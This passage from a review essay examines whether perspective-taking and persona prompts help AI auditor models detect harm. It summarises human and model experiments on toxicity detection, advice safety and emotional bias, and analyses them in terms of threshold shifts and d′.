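That last result suggests that the benefit can extend from one person to a whole group, as does a later study that Galinsky co-wrote on encounters between black and non-black people. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2011), where he worked, people who had taken the perspective of a member of another racial group showed fewer signs of bias in their facial expressions and behaviour when they then met someone of that race. Auditors prejudiced against recent immigrants might likewise treat the tenant's complaint more fairly after imagining her day.

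But the mechanism that makes perspective-takers fairer could also make them less accurate. Galinsky and Moskowitz drew on earlier work by Davis and colleagues, who found that perspective-takers attribute more of their own traits to the other person, whether they imagine that person's feelings or imagine themselves in that person's place. This overlap may make people kinder, but it may also lead a reviewer who reads regulations all day to imagine a tenant who reads them just as easily and finds the deadline.

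Dropping a stereotype does not guarantee a better guess either. The idea that recent immigrants may struggle with official English is a generalisation, but it is true of this tenant, and it is the fact that matters here.

Perspective-taking can even make people more likely to act on stereotypes. Galinsky, Wang and Ku (2008), in *Perspective takers behave more stereotypically*, found that people who took the perspective of a professor did better on an analytic task, while those who took the perspective of a cheerleader did worse. People who took an elderly person's perspective competed less than those who took an African American's. Participants had absorbed the stereotype into their view of themselves and acted on it. An auditor that did the same may read the housing case less carefully when prompted to answer as a woman who speaks little English, because it associates poor English with poor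 reasoning. The auditor needs to recognize what the tenant will miss, so it has to notice those things itself.

### Twenty-five tests of accuracy

Most people expect perspective-taking to improve understanding. When Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described experiments of this kind to 336 people, 68% predicted that participants advised to put themselves in the other person's shoes would guess better than those given no such advice. The researchers began with a similar expectation, and they ran 25 experiments with about 2,800 participants partly because they kept looking for a situation in which it would hold.

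The first 15 experiments used standard tests with strangers. Participants identified emotions from photographs of faces, eyes or body postures, tried to distinguish real smiles from fake ones, or judged whether people on video were lying. Perspective-takers reported trying harder than the control group to see things from the other person's side. They were also slower in most of the tests and found the task slightly harder, yet they were a little less accurate (d = −0.26) and a little less confident (d = −0.20). Accuracy dropped significantly in only three of 16 comparisons and rose significantly in one.

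For the experiments on smiles and lies, where each answer was one of two options, the researchers also calculated d′, which measures how well participants could tell the two options apart, the ability an audit needs. It rose significantly in one of the three experiments on smiles but did not change significantly in the other two or in the one on lies.

Photographs of strangers give people little information to go on, so the next nine experiments mostly used people who had at least talked to each other. Couples, or strangers who had just had a short conversation, predicted each other's opinions or tastes in activities, films, jokes or art. In one experiment, business students acted out a performance review and then guessed what the other party thought. Perspective-takers' guesses were slightly further off on average than the other group's (d = 0.16), but there was no significant difference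 in the number of exact hits, the correlation between guesses and real answers, or confidence. Both groups greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right.

Pooled across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by d = −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the control group would be more accurate than a randomly chosen perspective-taker about 56% of the time. A loss that small would hardly matter in practice. The lack of a reliable gain across so many varied tests matters more for the case for perspective-taking prompts.

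### When a change of viewpoint does help

One task did show a reliable improvement. In a story, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants judged how likely Vicki was to look in each container when she came back. Those who took her perspective judged her less likely to look in the red one than the others did. The researchers left this task out of their accuracy figures because the participants' own knowledge of where the violin was was certain to mislead them, so relying on it less was bound to help.

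They argue that earlier research is often flawed because it studies pairs whose views are already known to differ, such as buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. When two people agree, moving away from one's own view makes guesses about the other's view less accurate. In a 1987 study by Hoch, husbands and wives would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that their spouse shared their own. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a later review, also concludes that perspective-taking is likely to increase accuracy only in very specific circumstances.

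Auditing for hidden harms may be one of those circumstances, since the reviewer finds the chatbot's answer easy and the tenant does not. A reviewer who assumes that tenants see things differently will catch the tenant's missed deadline, but will also flag answers that tenants understand well. Unless the standpoint helps the reviewer distinguish these cases, the reviewer will only flag more answers overall (a threshold shift).

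Taking another person's perspective can also mislead people when the two sides have opposed interests. Eyal, Steffel and Epley cite competitive negotiations in which people who took their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfishly the opponent would behave. Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, adds that taking the other side's perspective can push opponents further apart. In an audit of a chatbot that advises both tenants and landlords, an auditor that imagines the landlord's perspective may attribute to him a motive he does not have.

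The 25 experiments largely did not test whether perspective-taking helps people who would otherwise not think about the other person, because the control groups also had to guess what somebody thought or felt. A reviewer who checks an answer against the benefit rules may not think about the tenant at all. The researchers note that perspective-taking might still prompt people to use knowledge they would otherwise overlook, which is different from giving them new insight. For example, the reviewer may know that people skim long official letters and only need a reminder to consider it. If so, a neutral question about whether the answer could cause real harm may provide much of the same reminder.

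### Asking instead of imagining

The last of the 25 experiments compared imagining a partner's views with asking about them, in 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with each of 20 statements. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements, without the numerical scale. A control group used whatever strategy they liked.

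| What the predictor did first | Average error, in scale points | Exact hits, of 20 | Hits they thought they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| No set strategy | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking about everything cut the average error by 40%, and the improvement was statistically significant on all three accuracy measures. Imagining the partner's day increased the average error by 17%, but the drop in accuracy was significant on only one measure. Each group had only about 20 couples.

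Participants predicted their partner's answers better after hearing them, but their confidence barely reflected the difference. Those who had imagined their partner's day believed they had 13.5 hits but had about four. An auditor's confidence in its picture of the tenant may be an equally poor guide to whether the picture is right.

Asking helped predictors only with the half of the statements they had discussed. On the other half, they did no better than the control group. The statements were designed to be unrelated, so this may understate how far answers carry over in ordinary life. Still, a city that asks tenants about its letters on rent arrears should not assume it has learned how they read messages about second jobs.

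### Guessing what a group would call toxic

*Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the human experiment closest to an audit. People read one text at a time and estimated how a particular group would judge it, and the researchers knew the group's actual judgment.

One experiment used 120 online comments, half of them aimed at women and half at men, with a balanced mix of mild and severe ones. In a preliminary survey, 546 people in the US, roughly half of them women, each rated 24 comments, which gave about 54 ratings per comment from each sex. The share of each sex who called a comment toxic or very toxic served as the true figure for that sex. For example, 53% of women and 36% of men rated a comment comparing male circumcision with female genital cutting as toxic. Another 258 people then estimated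 these percentages, some for one sex only and others for both at once.

The researchers judged each method by its mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between estimate and truth. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains on average, however many people answer. Variance is how much the estimate would change if different people had answered.

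To see how the two trade off, suppose that 60% of tenants would find the chatbot's answer hard to use. The city could ask ten randomly chosen tenants and take the share who say it is hard. Such polls are right on average, so the bias is zero, but a single poll might easily come out at 40% or 80%. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10, or 0.024. The city could instead ask ten office workers to estimate the percentage. Suppose their guesses average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The bias is then −0.20, or 0.040 when squared, and the variance is 0.20² ÷ 10, or 0.004. The table adds two other group sizes, and its last column is the square root of the mean squared error.

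| Who answers | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tenants | 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 15 points |
| 10 office workers | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.044 | 21 points |
| 1 tenant | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 49 points |
| 100 office workers | 0.040 | 0.0004 | 0.0404 | 20 points |

If everyone costs the same to reach, ten tenants are a better choice than ten office workers. If each tenant costs ten times as much, the city can reach only one tenant for the price of ten office workers, and the office workers are a much better choice. With ten times that budget, the city can reach ten tenants or 100 office workers, and the tenants are better again, because adding office workers reduces the variance but not the bias.

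Duan and colleagues found that when group members and outsiders cost the same to ask, asking members directly gave a lower error at every budget tested. Perspective-taking reduced variance, but the bias it added increased the error more than the lower variance reduced it. When members cost ten times as much as outsiders, outsiders' guesses were more accurate on small budgets, for instance those up to the price of ten outsiders. But ten outsiders cost as much as one member, and one member's answer is easy to beat because a single yes or no can only put the estimated share at 100% or 0%.

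Two variations reduced the bias. People tended to do better when they estimated the views of their own sex. Outsiders also did better when they estimated the views of women and men together than when they considered only the other sex, and their estimates then beat direct answers over a wider range of budgets. The experiment does not show why, but perhaps the comparison made people think about where the two groups differ instead of how offensive the comment was in general. An audit could easily make a similar comparison by asking how the tenant and a benefits lawyer would each read the chatbot's answer.

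People typically underestimated how many would object to toxic comments and overestimated how many would object to harmless ones. Some of this bias may be arithmetic, because if nobody finds a comment toxic, any mistake has to be an overestimate. An auditor with this bias would underrate the worst harms and exaggerate trivial ones, which would be a problem when ranking them by seriousness. The auditor might still put the cases in roughly the right order, and a suitable cutoff could then separate them. The study measured errors in the estimated percentages, not how well people could tell toxic comments from harmless ones, so its results don't show whether perspective-taking would help or hurt an audit that only has to decide what to flag.

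Duan and colleagues also combined the two methods. Their algorithm estimated each outsider's usual error, separately for toxic and harmless comments, and subtracted it, then adjusted the results using one, two or three direct answers per comment from the group. On a limited budget, the combination was more accurate than either method alone, but on a large budget direct answers alone were usually best. The researchers say they do not recommend replacing members of a group with outsiders who imagine their views.

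Like the office workers, an auditor model is easy to consult but is not a tenant. Running it 100 times would average out its random errors, but not a mistaken idea of tenants that appears in every run. A few tenants' answers could help correct such a mistake if it follows a regular pattern. It is not yet known whether models' ideas of a group are more or less biased than people's.

The study probably makes direct answers look somewhat better than they would be in a real audit. The researchers drew them from the same survey that defined the truth, so they were unbiased by construction, whereas tenants who volunteer for a city's audit might be more fluent or better informed than its other tenants. But women and men in the US share much more experience than a benefits official and a recent immigrant, so the official's guesses could also be further off than those in the study.

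People also know whether a comment offends them, but they may not know whether an answer will harm them. The tenant who misses the deadline may say the chatbot's answer was fine, because she does not yet know she has misunderstood it. The city would learn more by asking her what she plans to do next and checking whether that includes sending in the form within 28 days.

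## Tests of whether affected-person prompts help models detect harm

Most tests of affected-person prompts use hateful or offensive text, because large human-labeled collections of it exist. In these tests, giving a model a persona often changed how much it flagged but rarely made it clearly better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Its accuracy seems to have risen or fallen largely depending on whether it had been flagging too much or too little beforehand.

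### Perspective-taking prompting as a way to revise text

The best-known method of this kind, perspective-taking prompting (PeT), is for rewriting text, not for auditing it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Walking in Others’ Shoes* to let a model clean up its own answers. The model first treats its draft as a comment that will appear on, say, a media platform, and lists five possible audiences from different demographic groups. It is then told to imagine either how each audience feels or how it would feel in their place. The wording of this step comes from Batson's experiments with listeners and includes the advice not to worry about attending to all the information. Finally, the model rewrites the draft once, using its responses as feedback.

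The main test used 1,604 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Each model continued each opening 25 times, and a separate classifier scored the continuations. The table shows the toxicity probability, which is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | GLM-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Request to avoid toxic content | 0.112 | 0.183 |
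| Plain self-correction | 0.064 | 0.120 |
| Self-correction with scores from an outside toxicity tool | 0.034 | 0.075 |
| PeT, imagine-other | 0.021 | 0.070 |
| PeT, imagine-self | 0.022 | 0.072 |

Three students rated a sample of ChatGPT's texts without knowing which method produced each one, and their ratings agreed with the classifier's. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is most toxic, they rated texts from plain self-correction 1.50 on average and texts from the two versions of PeT about 1.2.

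This is good evidence that PeT improved these two models' revisions, but it does not show that the models became better at recognising harm. The researchers chose the openings because they led to toxic text, and the model rewrote every draft, even if nothing was wrong with it. A method that replaced every draft with something bland would also have scored well. To measure detection, the researchers would have needed to count how often the imagined audiences objected to toxic drafts and how often to harmless ones.

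One PeT example looks like detection of a hidden harm. A draft urged readers to help "those dangerous people" who struggle with drugs, and the model imagined that advocacy organisations would find the comment inappropriate. The draft is kindly meant, so a filter for rude words might well pass it. But PeT also gave the model five sets of criticisms to work from, while plain self-correction gave it none, so five general criticisms that weren't written from anyone's perspective might have worked as well.

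The results on bias are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues had the models continue 1,500 prompts that mention gender or race, and measured how positive the text was on a scale from −1 to 1. For the gender prompts, ChatGPT's average rose from 0.27 to 0.56 with imagine-other and to 0.80 with imagine-self, and with imagine-self the difference between the sexes almost disappeared. But a model that praises everyone would also get high scores with little difference between groups, even if the praise is stereotyped. A second measure was the difference in regard that the text showed for racial groups, where lower is better. Imagine-other scored 0.014, slightly better than plain self-correction at 0.017, while imagine-self did worse at 0.021. Human raters had already given the unrevised text 1.20 out of 5 for bias, which left little room for improvement. The researchers also noticed that text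 from methods with several steps, including PeT, could drift from the prompt's meaning. Results on bias were mixed for three open-source models.

The models on which PeT was first tested are long out of date. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) later compared their own method, *DeFrame*, with eight existing prompting methods for reducing bias on eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but they left out PeT. Their results suggest that revision alone can greatly reduce bias. When Llama 3.1 8B revised its answers to questions about disability without any extra guidance, its bias score fell from 7.0 to 1.5, where 0 is unbiased. The full method, which also had the model reword the question and write itself a fairness guideline, reduced the score to 0.2.

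Another early method used standpoints to broaden answers. In *Your Large Language Model is Secretly a Fairness Proponent*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model invent four people with a stake in a question, such as whether a man should pay a bride price. The four debated for up to three rounds, a "clerk" summarised the debate, and six invented jurors voted on the summary. The resulting answers included more viewpoints, and the jurors rejected them less often. Using more standpoints may likewise yield more ideas in an audit that collects suggestions. However, the jurors came from the same model as the debaters, so their approval is weak evidence that the answers were good.

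### Six pairs of personas

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested detection directly on 1,200 statements from ToxiGen, a collection that GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers labelled as toxic or benign. ToxiGen concentrates on subtle hate, which is closer to hidden harm than slurs are. About 200 statements concerned each of six groups: Black people, Mexicans, Muslims, Jews, LGBTQ people and women. The model judged each statement once with a persona from the targeted group and once with one from outside it (white, Catholic, straight or male).

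The researchers first tried a shallow persona, a single line telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that it was, for example, Muslim and a data annotator. In all six pairs of personas, the one from the targeted group had a higher F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, than the one from outside it. The targeted-group persona also caught more hate in five pairs and the same amount in the sixth, while the outside-group persona usually did as well or better on harmless statements. But for every group, Gemini had a higher F1 with no persona than with either persona. The paper says that results without a persona typically fall between those of the two personas, but its own figures for shallow personas contradict this.

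The published error rates are enough to calculate d′ and the criterion c, where a higher c means the auditor is less likely to flag harm. The table covers two of the six groups.

| Statements about | Persona | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | None | 66.7% | 8.3% | 1.82 | 0.48 |
| | Black | 57.8% | 5.5% | 1.79 | 0.70 |
| | White | 55.6% | 4.6% | 1.83 | 0.77 |
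| Women | None | 54.3% | 3.5% | 1.92 | 0.85 |
| | Woman | 40.2% | 1.8% | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| | Man | 31.5% | 1.8% | 1.62 | 1.29 |

For statements about Black people, Gemini was equally good at telling hateful statements from harmless ones in all three conditions, but it was more reluctant to flag statements with either persona, and slightly more so with the white one. For statements about women, neither persona did better than no persona. The female persona had a higher d′ than the male one, but with so few statements, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

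Gajewska and colleagues then built what they call deeply contextualised personas. The model picked out keywords from a statement, searched Wikipedia for background on them and used that background to write a detailed character. For a post arguing that people born abroad should not be allowed to live in the United States, the Catholic character was Mrs. Eleanor Ainsworth, a small-town parishioner who worries about moral decline and unchecked immigration. The next table shows Gemini's results averaged over the six groups.

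| Persona | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6.7% | 1.60 | 0.79 |
| Shallow, targeted group | 41% | 4.3% | 1.53 | 1.01 |
| Shallow, outside group | 36% | 4.0% | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Deep, targeted group | 58% | 8.4% | 1.63 | 0.61 |
| Deep, outside group | 54% | 8.9% | 1.62 | 0.70 |

Shallow personas made Gemini flag less and deep ones made it flag more, but average d′ stayed between 1.48 and 1.63. Deep personas from outside the targeted group raised sensitivity about half as much as those from inside it, which is hard to explain if the gain came from taking the targeted person's perspective. The Wikipedia background or the longer prompt might explain it. The study did not include a neutral prompt with the same background, which would have helped settle the question.

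Some pairs of personas differed much more than the averages did. With deep personas, Gemini's d′ for statements about LGBTQ people was 1.83 with the LGBTQ persona and 1.22 with the straight persona, which wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless statements. For statements about Black people, d′ was higher with the white persona (2.14) than with the Black persona (1.80). The targeted-group persona had the higher d′ in three of the six pairs, the number expected by chance. The same was true of GPT-4.1-mini, which the researchers tested only with deep personas. Its average d′ was 1.64 for the targeted-group personas and 1.56 for the others.

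The targeted-group personas looked better when scored by F1, which was higher for them in four of six pairs on each model. For statements about Muslims, Gemini's F1 was 0.64 with the deep Muslim persona and 0.58 with the Catholic one, although d′ was lower for the Muslim persona (1.31 against 1.52). When a model misses more than half the hateful statements, any change that makes it flag more tends to raise F1.

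The individual mistakes that the paper describes also point more to a threshold shift than to a better understanding of the text. Targeted-group personas caught implied stereotypes that outside-group personas tended to miss, such as the claim that a man should head the household and have the last word. But the targeted-group personas were also more sensitive to ambiguous statements that only reported abuse, including one in which someone listed the antisemitic names they had been called. A persona that was better at telling harmful text from harmless text would have got both kinds of case right.

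### Twenty-one personas on three models

*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested three models (GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B) on 500 social media posts from the HateXplain collection. Human annotators had labelled 301 of the posts normal, 75 offensive and 124 hate speech. Each model classified the posts with a neutral prompt and with 21 personas, each defined by one trait, such as being Muslim, 15 years old, right-wing or lonely. The prompts were otherwise the same, which makes this a fairer comparison than most.

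The effect depended on the model. Eleven of the 21 personas significantly improved Mistral's performance, while 16 significantly worsened Qwen3's and none clearly improved it. GPT-OSS's performance changed least overall, though the Black persona noticeably improved it.

All three models overestimated harm on average, with or without a persona. They often labeled normal posts as offensive or offensive posts as hate speech. Under almost every persona, GPT-OSS classified more than half of the merely offensive posts as hate speech. Personas that scored well, including the male, white, right-wing, atheist and "not lonely" ones, overestimated harm less.

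The published figures are enough to work out where the gains came from. Yang and colleagues measured error as the average distance from the human label, where calling a normal post offensive counts as 100 and calling it hateful counts as 200. They also reported the error for 294 posts with no target group, most of which were normal. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and covers the remaining posts, which include most of the offensive and hateful ones.

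| Model and prompt | All 500 posts | 294 posts with no target | Other 206 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, neutral | 71.7 | 96.7 | 36 |
| Mistral, atheist | 55.1 | 71.2 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS, neutral | 64.3 | 83.1 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS, Black | 56.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
| Qwen3, neutral | 58.8 | 75.8 | 35 |
| Qwen3, not lonely | 58.7 | 69.4 | 43 |

About 90% of the improvement in Mistral and GPT-OSS came from the posts with no target. The personas mainly stopped the models from flagging ordinary posts as offensive. Qwen3 also did better on those posts with its best persona, but its performance fell by as much on the others. A higher threshold for flagging posts would produce this pattern, because it helps a model that flags far too much but helps less, or does damage, once the model starts to miss real hate. The study does not report sensitivity and false-positive rates for each persona, so some of Mistral's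 gain could still come from better separation of hateful posts from harmless ones.

The same few personas generally did best, whichever group a post targeted. Religious personas did not do best on posts about religion, nor female personas on posts about gender, though they should have if the personas had contributed knowledge of what hurts a particular group. For posts about religion, the best personas on GPT-OSS were the political centrist, the Black person and the right-winger. For posts about race, the best on Mistral were the atheist, the person who is not lonely and the white person.

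The personas also tended to agree with each other, which Yang and colleagues measured with Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Within each category of trait, α was 0.81 to 0.86 for GPT-OSS, 0.52 to 0.66 for Qwen3, and 0.83 to 0.89 for Mistral, except for political views, where Mistral's α was 0.57. An auditor who asked GPT-OSS for the opinions of a Muslim, a Hindu and an atheist would therefore get much the same opinion from each, and their agreement would not be independent confirmation. Low agreement is not necessarily a sign of insight, since Qwen3 had the most varied personas and gained the least from them.

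When the personas' labels did differ, stereotypes may have been the cause. One post, which the annotators had labelled hate speech, said that white South Africans still manage to look corporate in swimming costumes. GPT-OSS called it hate speech when answering as a person with higher education, offensive as a left-winger or a person with no formal education, and normal as a right-winger. For the persona without formal education, it first analysed the post in neutral terms and then switched to lines such as "I ain't never been to school much". It was playing a character that probably does not resemble real people with little schooling.

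The models also had to pick out the words that justified each label. No persona significantly improved these choices on any model, and several made them significantly worse. This is a drawback for an audit, because a correct flag with the wrong reason could lead staff to fix the wrong part of the chatbot's answer to the tenant.

### Scoring a persona against the group it represents

The labels in these two studies came from crowd workers or annotators in general, so the tests would count a persona as wrong if it reproduced a minority's view that most annotators did not share. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing each persona with the ratings of people of the same race and gender. Its prompt, based on the idea in PeT, told the model to imagine that it was, for example,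 an Asian woman, consider how it would feel about a social media post, and then judge whether the post was offensive.

In a test of eight personas on eight models, the persona prompt was significantly more accurate than a default prompt in 34 of the 64 combinations and significantly less accurate in seven. The other 23 showed no significant difference.

| Persona | Posts the group rated offensive | Models that improved, of 8 | Models that got worse |
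|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 57% | 7 | 0 |
| Asian man | 37% | 7 | 1 |
| White woman | 54% | 6 | 1 |
| Asian woman | 51% | 6 | 1 |
| Hispanic man | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Black woman | 54% | 2 | 1 |
| Native man | 41% | 1 | 0 |
| Hispanic woman | 65% | 1 | 2 |

This is the most favourable result for imagine-self prompts in any of the detection tests, but the two prompts set different tasks. The default prompt cast the model as an expert in linguistic analysis and did not specify whose ratings it had to match. Both prompts defined offensiveness partly as whether a post could offend anyone, which is a low bar, but only the persona prompt then narrowed the question to one kind of person. That detail alone may have been enough to improve the match. Comparing the persona prompt with one that simply asked for white men's likely ratings would test whether imagining adds anything.

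The persona also matched the person who rated the post, who did not necessarily belong to the group that the post insulted. The seven models that improved with the white male persona became better at predicting white men's opinions, which is different from noticing harm to an affected person.

A threshold shift probably explains part of the result. Atil and colleagues examined the poor results for Hispanic women, who had rated the largest share of posts offensive, and found that persona prompts made the models answer "not offensive" more often. That tendency lowers accuracy more when most posts are offensive. It can't be the whole explanation, because white men also rated more than half of the posts offensive and their persona helped almost every model. We can't calculate d′ without separate error rates for offensive and inoffensive posts.

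Four of the eight models were trained to reason at length before answering. The persona prompt improved results in 23 of 32 combinations for the ordinary models and worsened them in two, but for the reasoning models it improved only 11 and worsened five. The researchers suggest that reasoning models may already consider other people's perspectives without being told to. If so, the prompt would add less to current models, most of which reason before they answer.

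Using the group's ratings helped more than naming the group in the prompt. One alternative prompt described values that Gemini 1.5 Pro had derived from 14 of the group's ratings. It beat the default in 42 combinations and lost in eight. Another, which a second model had refined using 100 of the group's ratings for training and 100 for checking, won in 43 combinations and lost in five. The best method was a small classifier that learned from a fifth of the group's ratings how to combine the verdicts from all four prompts. It beat the default in 58 combinations and lost in none. Duan and colleagues found much the same when people did the guessing.

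### Personas with no stake in the case

Even a persona unrelated to who is harmed can change a model's verdicts. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to judge whether posts were hate speech while adopting each of the 16 personality types of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which has weak scientific support. Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers as an ENFP and as an ESFP on 63% of the posts in one collection, although the two types differ in only one of four letters. As an ESFP, it leaned towards "yes" on every post, so its answers did not distinguish hate speech from other posts.

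The differences between personality types in the models did not match those in people either. In a survey of 293 students and university staff, the types that flagged most had "feeling" in their description, whereas the models were more inclined to answer "yes" when given "thinking" types. In a plot of the answers, the human types lay close together, while those of Qwen2.5-7B were widely scattered. An auditor who adds a few words about a tenant's temperament to make her seem more real could therefore change the flagging rate greatly without noticing.

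Political personas have a more regular effect. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) placed personas on a map with four quadrants. Those from the top right usually had the highest precision and low sensitivity, while those from the bottom left flagged more and had more false positives. This again looks like a threshold shift, and it fits Yang and colleagues' finding that the right-wing persona over-flagged less. An auditor model might give a tenant's persona political views without being asked, as Gemini did with Mrs. Ainsworth.

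### Why the results conflict

Differences in how readily each model flagged text before it received a persona explain much of the apparent conflict. Gemini missed half of the hateful statements and flagged few harmless ones, so a short persona that made it flag less lowered its score. Mistral flagged many ordinary posts as offensive, so personas that made it flag less raised its score. The models that Atil and colleagues tested also moved towards "not offensive". Short demographic personas may therefore tend to make models flag less, which would be a problem for audits that use them to find more harm. The personality types show that this tendency isn't universal, and nobody has established its cause.

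The source of the labels also matters, because crowd labels may hide a real benefit of a persona. *PluriHarms* (2026) collected U.S. residents' ratings of how harmful various prompts are, and found that the ratings depended on the rater as well as the prompt. Predictions tailored to the rater were more accurate than predictions of a consensus. Using a group's own labels solves this problem, but then a prompt can gain accuracy merely by naming the group, which is also a problem in the study by Atil and colleagues.

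The choice of test cases can also create differences between groups that are unrelated to the auditor's standpoint. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. But eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and the test included such items only for some groups. When the study compared sentences that were identical except for the group named, most of the gap in false positives disappeared, while differences in missed hate remained. A fair test of a standpoint would therefore use the same types of case for every group. Reclaimed slurs deserve a separate test because a standpoint might actually help a model distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. Gajewska and colleagues cite earlier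 work by Fröhling and others in which a Black persona made a model more likely to recognize that such a word might be reclaimed.

A one-line persona gives the model little more than a cue about how a certain kind of person might answer, and the model may fill in the rest from stereotypes. Deep personas, which added background knowledge, made Gemini catch more hate, but they did so even when the persona had the wrong standpoint. On present evidence, an organisation that wants its auditor model to know more about a group should first try adding that information to a neutral prompt.

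All this evidence comes from models that were at least a year old, or fairly small, by late 2026. A frontier model might have a better-placed threshold to begin with, or a better idea of how people in a particular situation read a text, but these results don't establish either.

### Harms other than hateful text

The housing chatbot's answer to the tenant contains nothing hateful, so tests on advice are more relevant to this case than tests on slurs. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. People who had worked in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. The high-vulnerability profiles combined several problems, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of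 each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a client with a given profile.

Without a client profile, the judge rated the answers about 5 on average, or "safe". With the profile of a high-vulnerability client, it rated the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The drop appeared for all three models and in both subjects, health and finance. For medium-vulnerability clients, ratings fell by about a point for health advice and hardly changed for financial advice. For low-vulnerability clients, they stayed the same or rose slightly, so the judge had not simply become stricter about everything.

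The study can't show whether the lower ratings were right. Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate the judge against human experts, and they had no set of answers known to be safe for vulnerable clients. A judge that reads about a client's debts and illnesses may mark an answer down even if the client could follow it without trouble.

The researchers also tested whether the audited systems gave safer advice when users revealed more about themselves. They added up to five facts to each question, either the ones professionals considered most important or the ones users said they were most likely to mention. Neither set fully closed the gap between the two kinds of rating. So an auditor who relies on what the tenant types into the chatbot may miss what makes the answer risky for her.

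In decisions about who receives something, such as a loan or a flat, measured bias can depend on how the question is worded. Lim and colleagues tested yes-or-no decisions about people whose gender and race the prompt stated, then rewrote each question so that "no" was the favourable answer instead of "yes". When "yes" was favourable, Gemma 3 12B gave non-binary people odds of a favourable decision about 1.24 times those of men. When "no" was favourable, the figure fell to about 0.78. Several existing prompts for reducing bias reduced it in some of these tests and increased it in others. The study tested models that make decisions, not models that audit them, and it did not vary the standpoint. It still gives auditors a reason to check whether their verdicts stay the same when the question changes from "is this answer harmful?" to "is this answer safe?" before they attribute any difference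 to a persona.

Of these experiments, the one on advice is closest to the tenant's case. The judge gave lower ratings when it was told about the client's circumstances, but it was never asked to imagine being the client. This result supports telling an auditor model that the tenant reads little English and has no one to help her with the form. It doesn't show whether the model would notice more if it were also asked to imagine being her.

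## Experiments on emotional distortion in models

An auditor model that imagines how the tenant feels may give her loss more or less weight than the facts support. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested for this distortion by changing how a case was told, or what feelings the prompt brought up, while keeping the facts much the same. The models' judgments often changed, but not always in the same direction.

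These experiments, like the human donation experiments, resemble ranking harms more than finding them. The models' tasks were to choose how much money to give, rate how serious an event was or assign blame, and the text usually stated outright what had gone wrong. Most of the questions had no correct answer, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate or a d′ from the results.

### One named child or millions of hungry people

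The largest study of this kind, *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), repeats the donation experiments about Rokia, the hungry girl from Mali, with models in place of people. Raiyan ran ten experiments on 16 models from nine companies and collected 51,955 usable answers. Typically, the prompt told the model that it had earned $5 for a survey and could donate any whole-dollar amount to charity. Some prompts described one child, such as Rokia, and others gave figures for hunger in several African countries.

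In the first experiment, the models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 in response to the statistics. That is an identifiable victim effect of d = 0.22, about twice the average that Lee and Feeley found in people before correction for publication bias. But the models differed widely, as a selection of them shows.

| Model | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
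| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

A city that replaced Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5.2 as its auditor could therefore reverse the direction of the distortion, and a correction designed for Kimi K2.5 would make GPT-5.2's distortion worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the maximum score every time, so its measured distortion of zero does not show that it is impartial.

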